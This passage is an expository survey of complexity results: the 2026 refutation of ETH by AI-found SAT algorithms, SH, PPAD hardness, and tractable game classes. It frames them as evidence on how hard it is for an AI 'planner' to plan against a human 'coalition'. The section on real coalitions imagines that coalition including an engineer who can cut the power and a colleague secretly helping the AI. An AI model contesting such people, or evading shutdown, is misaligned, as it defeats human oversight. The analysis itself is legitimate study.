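The main evidence for P ≠ NP is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of the thousands of NP-complete problems, even though a fast algorithm for one would solve them all. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that OpenAI tried a model on about 4,000 open mathematical problems and released 372 results in early October, none of them a proof of P ≠ NP. The lack of a proof is weak evidence about whether P ≠ NP is true, since a model would also fail to prove a false statement. It is more relevant that models good enough to refute ETH haven't produced a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

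Evidence for P ≠ PPAD has grown. Cryptographers have shown that PPAD is hard if certain codes are hard to break. One such argument assumes that linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve. Another also assumed ETH, so it no longer works as it stands. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) adds another link to cryptography, through functions on a grid where raising the input never lowers the output. Such a function always leaves some point unchanged. Finding such a point is a problem in PPAD, so if it is hard, PPAD is hard too.

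*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) constructs a PPAD problem that is hard on average for algorithms that can look up entries in a huge table of random bits. This goes beyond the worst case, which few results in this area do. It doesn't prove that P ≠ PPAD, because real programs have to replace the table with a formula whose output only looks random.

The cryptographic assumptions are conjectures too. Aaronson has heard that AI companies are starting to investigate whether their internal models can break important cryptographic schemes.

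PPAD-ETH has the least support of the open assumptions. Theorists have proved exponential lower bounds for algorithms that can only run the programs S and P in the End-of-Line problem and look at their outputs. PPAD-ETH is the assumption that reading the programs' code wouldn't help much either. The main evidence for it is that nobody has found a way to use the code to solve the problem much faster, and until October the evidence for ETH was similar.

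### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses list at most three conditions each. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. By 1999, better algorithms had reduced this to cⁿ for smaller and smaller c. That year, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that c can't get arbitrarily close to 1, and their conjecture became the standard assumption for proving that problems take a specific amount of time.

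On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes ETH, and Anthropic released another the same month, as Molter (2026) recounts in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*. Both algorithms, which AI models found, count a formula's satisfying assignments in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), for clauses of any fixed length. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the running time eventually falls below cⁿ for every c greater than 1.

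Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's version works. It represents the formula as K tables of numbers, where every pair of tables shares a string of bits. The number of satisfying assignments is a sum over all settings of these bits, and each term is a product of one entry from each table. The algorithm rewrites the requirement that tables have the same values for their shared bits as a list of simpler terms to add and subtract. Each of these terms takes little computation if the tables are combined in the right order. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the merged problem.

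Each extra level of this process squares the number of tables, K, and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Halving the exponent takes two levels, which raise K to the fourth power. If K starts at 1,000, the first halving needs 10¹² tables and the second needs 10⁴⁸. This is why the running time contains a √log and why the algorithm is useless in practice.

### When the new algorithms start to win

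Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before the proved running times beat those of the best older methods, then improved Anthropic's algorithm to lower that size.

| Algorithm | Type of formula | Size at which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | As many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic's, improved | As many clauses as variables | about 2^420 clauses |
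| OpenAI's, version in its appendix | As many clauses as variables | about 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables |
| Anthropic's, improved | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

The observable universe contains very roughly 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write down even the smallest of these formulas. The figures use only the leading term of each running-time bound, so they are lower limits on where the proved guarantee starts to give an advantage. Stefan Szeider found that the main version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless there are at least 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables.

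The smaller thresholds came within days of the original papers, but Majdoddin proved a limit on how far similar algorithms can lower them. In the same leading-term model, no algorithm in a broad family that includes Anthropic's can win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so a practical version would need an approach outside that family.

### Why PPAD-ETH survives

The new algorithms also speed up End-of-Line. If the programs S and P have a total length of n, a formula of roughly length n can express "this string is a solution", so the SAT algorithms can find a solution in about 2^(n/√log n) steps, ignoring smaller factors. This is consistent with PPAD-ETH as originally worded, which only requires the exponent to be at least n divided by some power of log n. As Deng and colleagues note, √log n is such a power. So Rubinstein's lower bound for two players and the 2026 extension to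 larger errors don't need restating.

An algorithm that reduced the SAT exponent to n^0.99, however, would refute PPAD-ETH by the same translation. At n = 2^1,000, dividing n by √log n makes the exponent about 32 times smaller, while replacing n with n^0.99 makes it 1,024 times smaller, and the gap widens as n grows.

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990 that, for any fixed ε above 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). This conjecture is called the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes using SH in place of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It also proves that SH is equivalent to the same conjecture about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n replacing the length L in the time bound.

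They also give a general rule for converting old results based on ETH into results based on SH. Suppose a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula of size s, counting variables and clauses, into a problem of size about s^b. SH then rules out solving that problem in time 2^(N^(1/b − ε)), where N is its size. For example, drawing a formula on a flat page so that none of its connections cross can square its size, so b = 2. ETH used to rule out any algorithm for these planar formulas whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. SH still rules out a running time of 2^(n^0.49).

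SH can't separate running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor, such as 2ⁿ and 2^(n log n). Molter derives some of these finer separations from an older conjecture about finding cliques, which are groups of nodes in a network that are all connected to each other.

SH could also fail. As a fallback, Brunner and colleagues suggest conjecturing that the exponent must be at least some fixed power of L, even if that power is less than 1.

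### Restating a result about the best equilibrium

The change of assumption matters for computing the best equilibrium. Some equilibria are bad for everyone, so a mediator might want an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem in two-player games would solve SAT in about 2^√n steps, which would contradict ETH. ETH has been neither proved nor refuted.

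The reduction is still valid, so we can start from SH instead. Up to logarithmic factors, it turns a formula of size s into a game with N = 2^√s actions per player, so a formula of size 10,000 gives 2^100 actions. An algorithm that takes N³ steps on the game would take 2^(3√s) steps on the formula, or 2^300 in this example. SH rules out an algorithm this fast because √s is a much smaller power of s than SH allows.

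The conversion rule gives a stronger result when log N measures the game's size. Since log N is about s^(1/2), b = 1/2, and SH rules out any algorithm that takes 2^((log N)^(2−ε)), or N^((log N)^(1−ε)), steps. With ε = 0.1, such an algorithm would solve the formula in 2^(s^0.95) steps. The known method, which searches through small samples of actions, takes about N^(log N) steps for a fixed error.

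The restated theorem is slightly weaker than the original because it no longer rules out savings smaller than a fixed power of log N, such as a running time of N^(log N/log log N). It still rules out every polynomial-time algorithm.

An assumption other than ETH also suggests that finding a good approximate equilibrium is hard. Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer showed that the problem is at least as hard as finding a small group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a random network, which many researchers believe is hard in typical cases.

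A more recent result needs the same repair. In September 2026, six weeks before ETH was refuted, Golowich used it to prove a bound on free games. In a free game, two teammates each receive an independent random question and must answer without talking, so it is a one-round version of team planning. Under this bound, estimating the team's best winning rate to within ε takes about N^((log N)/ε²) steps, where N is the size of the table that lists the winning answers. The proof uses ETH only to exclude algorithms that reduce the exponent by a fixed power. SH excludes them too, so the bound should still hold.

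### A conjecture with an announced proof

The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns generalised circuits, which are networks of arithmetic gates that may contain loops. Finding numbers that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-hard. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that the problem stays hard even when a solution is allowed to violate a small fixed fraction of the gates. For games, this would mean that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard even when a small fraction of the players are allowed to play arbitrarily badly.

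Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) recount in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* that the conjecture was proposed in the hope of proving the lower bound for two-player games, but that Rubinstein proved the bound another way. Other researchers then based results on the conjecture, and those results were open to two objections: the conjecture might be false, or a more direct proof might make it unnecessary. Deligkas and colleagues answered the second objection for markets where buyers spend fixed budgets and will accept slightly less than the best bundle they can afford. They showed that finding prices for a broad class of these markets is PPAD-hard if and only if the conjecture is true.

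OpenAI has since announced a proof of the conjecture, which would answer the first objection. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the announced proof is for the original, stronger form, in which the reduction makes the problem only slightly larger. The small increase matters because a reduction that squared the size would weaken any running-time bound based on PPAD-ETH.

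If the proof holds, several results that rest on both this conjecture and P ≠ PPAD will need only P ≠ PPAD:

- the hardness of finding correlated equilibria to polynomial precision in the second family of games that Anagnostides and colleagues studied
- the hardness of pricing the budget markets above, and markets where people use artificial money to buy chances of getting scarce items
- the hardness of finding even a weak kind of correlated equilibrium in games that unfold over time, if players' strategies may depend only on the current state

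Golowich's bound on two-player equilibria would then need only PPAD-ETH.

The conjecture covers only some small fraction of broken gates. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found fractions above which particular versions of the circuit problem become solvable in polynomial time.

### Which barriers an AI could remove

October's results undermined some hardness assumptions and supported others. Besides ETH, AI overturned two conjectures about half a century old. Aaronson reports that an Anthropic model supplied the key idea for algorithms that find shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in about N^2.9995 steps, rather than N³, and three numbers that add up to zero in N^1.9992 steps, rather than N². AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which made many results about the hardness of approximation more secure. OpenAI's announced proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture would do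 the same for results about equilibria.

The claim that AI will never compute equilibria quickly assumes that P ≠ PPAD, an unproven conjecture that AI might one day prove or disprove. But no AI will find a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every team-planning problem, because theorists have proved that none exists.

Even that theorem doesn't establish how long it takes to plan against a coalition of 100 people. It implies that any polynomial time limit fails on some large enough inputs, but not how large they have to be. For any single contest, some fast program prints the best plan, though finding that program may be very hard. The fall of ETH also showed the difference between asymptotic results and particular inputs, since the new algorithms changed the theory of SAT without speeding up the solution of any formula that anyone could write down. To get a minimum planning time for 100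 people, theorists would need bounds with explicit constants for contests of that size, and the proofs about equilibria and teams don't provide them.

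## Proofs that many games are easier than the worst case

Fast algorithms often exist for games with extra structure, even when the general problem is hard. A contest between an AI and a coalition might have such structure, in which case the faster algorithms would usually help the coalition as well as the AI.

### Two sides with exactly opposite interests

Suppose the kicker in the penalty kick example shoots so hard to the right that a keeper who dives that way stops the ball only half the time. When both go right, the kicker then earns 0 on average instead of −1. If the kicker shoots left with probability p, the average payoff is 1 − 2p when the keeper dives left and p when the keeper dives right. The kicker wants the largest guaranteed average payoff v, which must satisfy both v ≤ 1 − 2p and v ≤ p. The solution is v = 1/3, at p = 1/3.

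This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a quantity subject to linear inequalities. It has one inequality for each of the opponent's actions, so a game with 1,000 actions per side needs only about 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 inequalities. George Dantzig designed a practical method for solving linear programs in 1947, and Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time method in 1979 (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, 2020).

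Long games with hidden information have too many strategies to list. In the 1990s Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel avoided listing them with a method called the sequence form. It gives each sequence of a player's own actions a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of the choices in it. If a poker player bets half the time with some hand, and then calls 40% of the time after a raise, "bet, then call" has a weight of 0.2. The weights for everything the player might do after the raise must add up to 0.5, the weight of the bet. This condition is linear, and so is the player's expected payoff against a fixed opponent, because the chance of any ending is the player's weight times the opponent's weight times the chance of the deal. A player who chooses between two actions after ten yes-or-no signals needs 2,048 weights, while a list would have about 10³⁰⁸ strategies. The method requires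 perfect recall, so it doesn't help a team whose members see different things.

Players can also approach an equilibrium through repeated play. Under a rule called regret matching, a player keeps a running total for each action, which tracks how much better that action would have done than the mix the player used. The player then picks among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. In the original penalty game, suppose the kicker's totals are 3 for left and 1 for right, so the kicker shoots left with probability 75%. If the keeper dives left, a left shot earns −1 and a right shot earns 1, so the mix earns 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. Left did 0.5 worse than the mix and right did 1.5 better, so both totals become 2.5 and the kicker shoots left or right with equal probability in the next round.

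A player's strategy in any one round may be poor, but the players' average strategies over many rounds are close to equilibrium. Suppose each player's regret per round is at most ε and the kicker has earned an average of u per round. Then no fixed action would have earned the kicker more than u + ε per round against the keeper's average strategy, and no fixed action by the keeper would have held the kicker's average strategy below u − ε. The two average strategies therefore form a 2ε-equilibrium. By a standard bound, ε is at most about 0.003 after a million rounds of this game. In games with many moves, players can keep separate totals at every decision point, as many poker programs do.

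A coalition whose members share everything they see and carry out a joint plan is effectively one player. If its interests are also exactly opposed to the planner's, both sides can use these methods. The hardness of finding equilibria and of planning for teams then disappears, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the game, though the game may be enormous. A coalition that computes its equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum expected payoff, however much more computing power the other side has.

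Some games that aren't zero-sum are also easy. For example, if each side chooses how hard to fight and their combined loss is the product of the two levels, the game is rank-one. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) notes that rank-one games have polynomial-time algorithms.

### Many players with few actions each

A linear program for a correlated equilibrium has one unknown for every combination of actions. With 100 players and two actions each, that makes 2¹⁰⁰ unknowns but only 200 incentive conditions, one for each action that the signal might recommend to each player. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm works on the program's dual, which has one unknown per incentive condition, so 200 in total. Each step uses only the players' expected payoffs when they randomise independently. The algorithm is therefore fast only if those payoffs are quick to compute, as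 Anagnostides and colleagues point out.

The hardness result for games where players have too many strategies doesn't rule out approximate solutions. Known algorithms find an approximate correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed error, even in games like poker. Players' average play also approaches a correlated equilibrium without a central computer if each player keeps swap regret low. A planner could use this to narrow down what such players will do, though a game may have many correlated equilibria.

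Approximate Nash equilibria are also fairly easy to find if the full payoff table counts as the input. *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* gives an algorithm that takes about N^(log log N) steps on a table of size N, which is close to polynomial. However, the table for a 100-player game holds about 10³² numbers.

### Crowds where only the numbers matter

In an anonymous game, each player cares how many others choose each action but not which others. Players can still have different payoffs. Suppose 1,000 workers are deciding whether to strike, and each has a different view of how many strikers would make it worthwhile. The number of other strikers runs from 0 to 999 and each worker has two actions, so 2,000 numbers describe one worker's payoffs, whereas a full table would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰. By the formula in *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*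 (Liu, 2026), three actions would take about 1.5 million numbers and ten about 3 × 10²². The description therefore stays small only when players have few actions.

A planner that knows how each worker randomises can also calculate the exact probability of every possible turnout. It adds the workers one at a time and updates the probabilities after each, which takes about 500,000 small steps.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave the first approximation algorithms in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007). *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2008) extended them to any fixed number of actions, but describes its algorithm as impractical. It lists congestion, voting and some auctions as examples of anonymous games. Even with two actions, an early method took n^O(1/ε²) steps for n players and an approximation error of ε, or roughly 10³⁰⁰ steps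 for 1,000 players and ε = 0.1. *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games* (2008) removed ε from the exponent of n.

*Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart, 2016) improved the accuracy by using the fact that every anonymous game has an ε-equilibrium in which everybody randomises at least a little. With ε = 0.1, each of the 1,000 workers strikes with a probability between 10% and 90%, so the turnout has a standard deviation of at least about 9.5. When turnout varies this much, a few summary statistics, such as its mean and variance, nearly determine the probability of each turnout. The algorithm can therefore go through a manageable list of candidate distributions and check whether the workers' own choices could produce each one.

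For games with n players and any fixed number of actions, an algorithm by Cheng and colleagues finds an ε-equilibrium in polynomial time, with ε only slightly larger than 1/n. With 1,000 players, ε is about 0.001 if we ignore constants. They also proved that getting ε slightly below 1/n in polynomial time would give an algorithm that works for any ε and runs in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

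Anonymous games become hard when the equilibrium must be extremely precise. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) proved this for seven actions, and Liu reduced the number to two. The proofs apply only when the allowed error is at most 2^(−n^c), where n is the number of players and c is some constant above 0. With c = 1/2 and 1,000 players, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and no planner would care about payoff differences this small. The proofs give players probabilities of very different sizes, so that tiny details of how many players choose each action reveal what particular individuals are doing. In graphical games, where it matters who does what, the problem stays hard even when the allowed error is almost half the payoff range.

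Anonymous games are also easier to learn. *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) points out that a polynomial number of questions about payoffs is enough to reveal the whole game, while games with many distinct players can require exponentially many.

### Why small influence isn't enough

A crowd might be easy to predict whenever no individual affects the others much. Theorists study this using Lipschitz games, where one player's change of action alters any other player's payoff by at most a small amount λ. Traffic is a standard example, since one extra car barely delays anyone. The game need not be anonymous, so some cars may affect a driver more than others do.

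Yaron Azrieli and Eran Shmaya proved that if influence is small enough, there is an approximate equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Specifically, this holds for any ε of at least λ√(8n log(2mn)), where n is the number of players and m is the number of actions. With two actions and λ = 1/n, that gives:

| Players | Error at which a non-random equilibrium must exist |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 |
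| 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The proof starts from an ordinary equilibrium and randomly draws one action for each player. Because there are many players and each has only a small influence, the random differences mostly cancel out, so some draw must leave everyone close to their best payoff. But the proof doesn't give a fast way to find that draw.

Goldberg and Katzman (2023), in *PPAD-complete approximate pure Nash equilibria in Lipschitz games*, proved that finding an approximate pure Nash equilibrium can be PPAD-complete even when each player has little influence on the others' payoffs. Their result covers games where the limit on that influence, λ, is ε/n^(3/4), where ε is the permitted error and n is the number of players. With 10,000 players, λ is 1/1,000 of the permitted error, but all the players together can shift a payoff by ten times that error. If their combined influence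 is below ε, the problem is trivial.

The proof takes a hard game with distinct players and replaces each player with a small crowd. The share of the crowd that picks an action stands in for the original player's probability of picking it. A large population of distinct factions can therefore be as hard to predict as a smaller group of distinct individuals. Goldberg and Katzman note that if a Lipschitz game is also anonymous, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a non-random equilibrium with an error of about λ times the number of actions, so anonymity helps the planner more than small influence does.

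### Crowds that change over time

Mean-field games extend the anonymous model to contests with many steps. They assume an infinitely large crowd of identical members, each responding to the share of the population in each state. A planner can then work with a few percentages instead of tracking every person. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) examines how well solutions for the infinite crowd apply to a finite one and how hard they are to compute.

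In the worst cases, the mean-field approximation is reliable for a contest of H steps only if the crowd has at least about 2^H members. Ten steps require about 1,000 people, and 33 steps require about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. In a smaller crowd, a player who follows the mean-field solution may give up an amount that grows in proportion to H. These worst cases involve crowds that amplify small deviations. If 1,000 people each toss a coin, the share of heads typically misses 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. If the crowd's reactions double every deviation at each step, that gap grows to about 50 points after five steps.

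If the crowd instead damps deviations or at least doesn't amplify them, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of people, so making the approximation ten times as accurate takes 100 times as many people. Yardim and colleagues proved a much worse bound for crowds that can amplify deviations in contests with no fixed end. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, a tenfold improvement can take about four million times as many people.

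They also proved that solving the infinite-crowd game can itself be PPAD-complete, even when the crowd affects only people's rewards and not how they move between states. Fast algorithms exist if the rewards are also monotone, which roughly means that an option becomes less attractive as more people choose it. This is true for commuters choosing between roads, but probably not for people deciding whether to join a resistance movement, which becomes safer and more likely to succeed as it grows.

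### Random and perturbed games

Hard games might also be so unusual that a planner would rarely meet one. One way to test this is to study games with random payoffs. Suppose two players have 100 actions each, which gives 10,000 pairs of actions. A pair is an equilibrium without randomising if each action is the best of that player's 100 replies to the other. Each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of this, so a game has one such equilibrium on average. About 63% of large random games have at least one.

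Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) proved that almost all large random two-player games have an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two actions. With n actions per player, a simple search for such equilibria takes about n³ log log n steps with high probability. But the chance of failure shrinks only like 1/log n, so rare failures that require an exponentially long search would dominate the average running time. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* gives an algorithm whose average running time is polynomial for random games where all payoffs are 0 or 1.

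Random games with many players can be easy enough for the players to solve by themselves. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) studied players with two actions each who switch to their best response one at a time, in random order. As the number of players grows, this process settles in about 63% of games, nearly every game that has a non-random equilibrium. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues proved in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) that the chance of settling approaches 100% if exact ties between payoffs are possible but rare. But if players switch in a fixed rotation instead, the share of games that settle falls to zero as the number of players or actions grows, as Wiese and Heinrich found in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* (2020).

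These results are weak evidence about real conflicts, where payoffs have shared causes and aren't independent random numbers. Smoothed analysis is a more demanding test, in which an adversary chooses the worst possible game and random noise then slightly changes every payoff. If a game were hard only because of a precise arrangement of payoffs, the noise would remove the hardness. Noise has this effect on the simplex method, Dantzig's algorithm for linear programs, which takes exponential time on some inputs but polynomial time on average after noise is added.

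Chen, Deng and Teng showed in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that adding a little random noise to the payoffs is unlikely to make two-player games easy to solve in general. An equilibrium of the perturbed game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, with an error about as large as the noise. Finding an approximate equilibrium is hard when the error shrinks as one over a polynomial in the number of actions, so noise that small can't make the problem easy unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem efficiently. They conjectured that noise of a fixed size would make the problem easy.

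Boodaghians and colleagues disproved the conjecture, under the same assumption about PPAD. Their proof replaces each action in a hard game with many copies. If a player spreads evenly over 10,000 copies, noise of about 0.1 per payoff averages out to about 0.001, while the original payoffs stay the same. A player might instead choose just a few copies whose noise happens to be favorable, so the proof adds a random zero-sum game that makes that choice easy to exploit.

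The construction makes the game far larger, though still by a polynomial factor. With the numbers in the proof, a hard game with 10 actions becomes one with 10¹⁰⁰ actions. The result also covers only exact or very nearly exact equilibria, and a planner could usually accept a larger error. So we can't rely on random noise to make every game easy, but the proof doesn't show that noisy games of realistic size are hard. Boodaghians and colleagues also mention games whose equilibria barely move when the payoffs change. Algorithms can find those equilibria efficiently.

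### Teams that are easier to plan for

Planning is easier for some teams because their members hardly interact until the end. Goldman and Zilberstein studied teams where each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and its observations depend only on that part. If the agents' combined observations also reveal the full state, planning is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete.

The problem is easier under these conditions because each agent can ignore its past. One of two robots on a 10 × 10 grid could see up to 100²⁰ sequences of positions in 20 steps. But its best policy depends only on its current square and the time, so a table with 2,000 entries, one for each square at each step, is enough. Choosing the entries for both robots together can still be hard, because the value of one robot's position depends on where the other is likely to be.

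If the robots have one fixed meeting point and every move carries the same penalty, the problem's complexity drops to P, because each robot can take its own quickest route. With several possible meeting points, the team can plan for each one and pick the best, as long as no robot would gain by changing its destination on the way.

These conditions are easily broken. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two rovers can push the same obstacle, so the result of one rover's push depends on the other's. An intelligent planner facing a coalition would have a similar effect. If it responds to one member's actions by changing its behaviour towards the rest, the members' problems are no longer separate.

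Sharing information helps in a wider range of games when observations are also informative. An example of an informative observation is a sensor that shows the true state with probability γ and a random state otherwise. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium can be PSPACE-hard if a game has only one of these two features. In zero-sum and fully cooperative games that have both, and where the sharing follows certain standard patterns, finding an approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

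When observations are informative, old ones matter less, so the algorithm can keep only a recent window of shared history. But its running time rises steeply as observations become less informative. For the version that learns the game from experience, the exponent in the time bound grows like 1/γ⁴, which is 16 for a sensor with γ = 0.5 and 10,000 for one with γ = 0.1. The bound also depends on the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the size of the team.

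Liu and Zhang found that computing a cooperative team's best joint plan, rather than just an equilibrium, requires further conditions, because even one step of their method is NP-hard for two agents. It becomes manageable if only one agent at a time can affect the state and rewards add up, if the agents' private information is nested, as in hierarchical games, or if the problem splits into separate parts, one for each agent. In that last case, if the agents share everything with a one-step delay, the running time is polynomial in the number of agents.

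### Which conditions a real coalition meets

A small command group in constant contact could come close to acting as one player, but a large coalition probably couldn't, particularly against a fast opponent. Liu and Zhang's results allow a sharing delay that is constant or grows with the logarithm of the contest's length. If the planner acts every minute for a year, this logarithm is about 19. A coalition that pools its information once a day has a delay of 1,440 steps. Even if each member sees only one of two things per minute, one member's private observations over a day can take about 10⁴³³ forms. So a planner that acts quickly could keep a coalition from meeting the conditions that make the problem easier.

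Anonymity is more realistic for mass behaviour. If an AI developer wants to know whether customers will boycott a product, the number who leave matters more than who they are. A planner can also divide a crowd into a few types. If 1,000 people belong to two groups of 500 and each person has two actions, there are 251,001 combinations of group totals. When every person's identity matters, just 40 people with two actions each have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

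Those forty might include an engineer who can cut the power, an official who can freeze bank accounts and a colleague who is secretly helping the planner. Averages help little when one person's choice can decide the outcome. Secret coordination can also undermine statistical predictions about a larger crowd. If 1,000 people each toss their own coin to decide whether to act, the planner can expect about 500 to act, give or take 16. If they all follow one secret coin toss, either everyone acts or nobody does, and the planner can't tell which in advance.

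A crowd of independent people with few options is therefore probably easier to plan against than a few dozen distinct people who coordinate in secret. But planning against forty people isn't necessarily infeasible. A planner that knew their strategies could estimate the value of each of its own plans by sampling. It would have the most difficulty if they kept their plans secret and changed them in response to its own.

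## Computer experiments on how often hard cases arise

A worst-case proof shows that hard inputs exist, but not how often a planner would meet one. Researchers have studied this by running solvers on equilibrium problems, team-planning problems and elections. The solvers mostly did far better than the worst-case bounds, though several of the test problems were easier than their size suggested.

### Guessing which actions an equilibrium uses

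The classical method for finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, published in 1964. It moves step by step along a path that must end at an equilibrium, like someone following the arrows in End-of-Line. In 2004 Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham compared it with a cruder method based on guessing.

Their solver guesses each player's support, the set of actions that the player ever uses. If the guess is correct, the probabilities are easy to find with a linear program, because all the actions in a player's support must have the same expected payoff and no other action may have a higher one. In the penalty kick, guessing that both players use both sides gives one equation per player, and the solution to each is 50%.

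The difficulty is the number of possible guesses. If each player has 300 actions, there are 90,000 ways to pick one action for each player, about 2 billion ways to pick two each, and about 10¹⁷⁸ ways to pick 150 each. The solver therefore starts with the smallest supports and tries pairs of similar size first.

The test games came from GAMUT, a program that generates random examples of many kinds of game from the research literature, such as price competition between firms. On two-player games with 300 actions each, guessing usually beat Lemke–Howson because most of these games had an equilibrium with very small supports, often a single action per player. The theorem about large random games would predict such small supports if the payoffs were random, but here they mostly reflect how the games in the literature are built, and so does the experiment's result.

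Two years later Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel published games designed to be hard for these methods. In the first family, Lemke–Howson takes exponentially many steps wherever it starts. But the only equilibrium of these games uses every action, so a solver that tried the full supports first would find it immediately. They then built a second family, in which one player has more actions than the other. Lemke–Howson is still exponentially slow on these games, and guessing supports also takes exponential time on average.

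Porter, Nudelman and Shoham also tested games with six players and five actions each. With three or more players, a guess is harder to check because a player's expected payoff depends on products of several opponents' unknown probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear. Guessing still did well against the leading methods of the time. But these games have only 93,750 payoffs each, while a game with twenty such players would have about 2 × 10¹⁵, so the experiments are weak evidence about games with many players.

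### Exact plans for two-agent teams

Most experiments on team planning use a small set of standard problems. In one of these, the tiger problem, two agents stand in front of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, each agent can open a door or listen for an unreliable hint. The agents can't talk, and they do best if they open the safe door together. Opening a door resets the problem.

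Each agent has three actions and two possible observations. In 2007, the only existing exact solver that could handle horizon 4 took several hours. Aras and colleagues solved it in 72 seconds by describing policies more compactly.

The next large advance came from a 2023 solver by Koops and others. It builds a joint policy one decision at a time, always extending the unfinished policy with the highest optimistic estimate of how much it could earn. Once a finished policy has the highest estimate, no other policy can beat it. The solver also merges histories that provably call for the same action. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) report in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** that it solves the tiger problem exactly at horizon 12 in under eight minutes if it starts with the value of a good plan. At that horizon, each agent has roughly 10¹⁹⁵⁴ policies.

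*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) still describes this as the state-of-the-art exact solver, and extends it to teams that can communicate only intermittently. Over sixteen years, the longest horizon solved exactly on the tiger problem rose from 4 to 12. On box pushing, a larger problem, the same solver reaches only horizon 5.

### Good plans over long horizons

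Solvers that aren't guaranteed to find the best plan can plan many more steps ahead. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012) describes a method that works backwards from the last step, keeping only a few candidate plans per agent at each step. It chooses plans that do well in situations the team is likely to reach. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the horizon. In a problem where two agents share a broadcast channel, the method reached a horizon of 100,000 within 24 hours, while earlier methods couldn't get past about 10.

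The original version was impractical for problems with many observations. With two actions, five observations and five plans kept per agent, it would have to evaluate about 39 million pairs of plans at every step. The improved version plans carefully only for the most likely observations and fills in the rest with a quick local search.

Seuken and Zilberstein introduced the box-pushing problem to test their improved method. Two robots on a small grid earn 10 points for pushing a small box to the goal and 100 for the large box, which moves only if both push at once. Each robot sees only what is directly in front of it, and its actions fail 10% of the time. The problem has 100 states, four actions and five observations. At horizon 100, the method scored 2,112 points, compared with −121 for random play. Seuken and Zilberstein called these results preliminary.

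Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this performance. It limits the loss from ignoring unlikely observations to T² × q × R, where T is the horizon, q is the largest chance of an ignored observation at any step, and R is the gap between the best and worst reward for one step. With T = 100 and q = 1%, the guarantee is uninformative because the limit is 100R, the most that any plan can lose over 100 steps.

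Koops and colleagues found a better way to judge a plan, by comparing its value with an upper limit on what any plan could earn. Their approximate solver considers only plans that depend on at most the last three observations, and it drops unpromising ones early. A companion program computes the upper limit, which is the most the team could earn if it were told the true state every few steps. No plan can earn more than this, because extra information can't hurt a team that plans optimally. An earlier solver had wrongly given 223.75 as the limit for box pushing at horizon 10, and Koops and colleagues found a plan worth 224.28.

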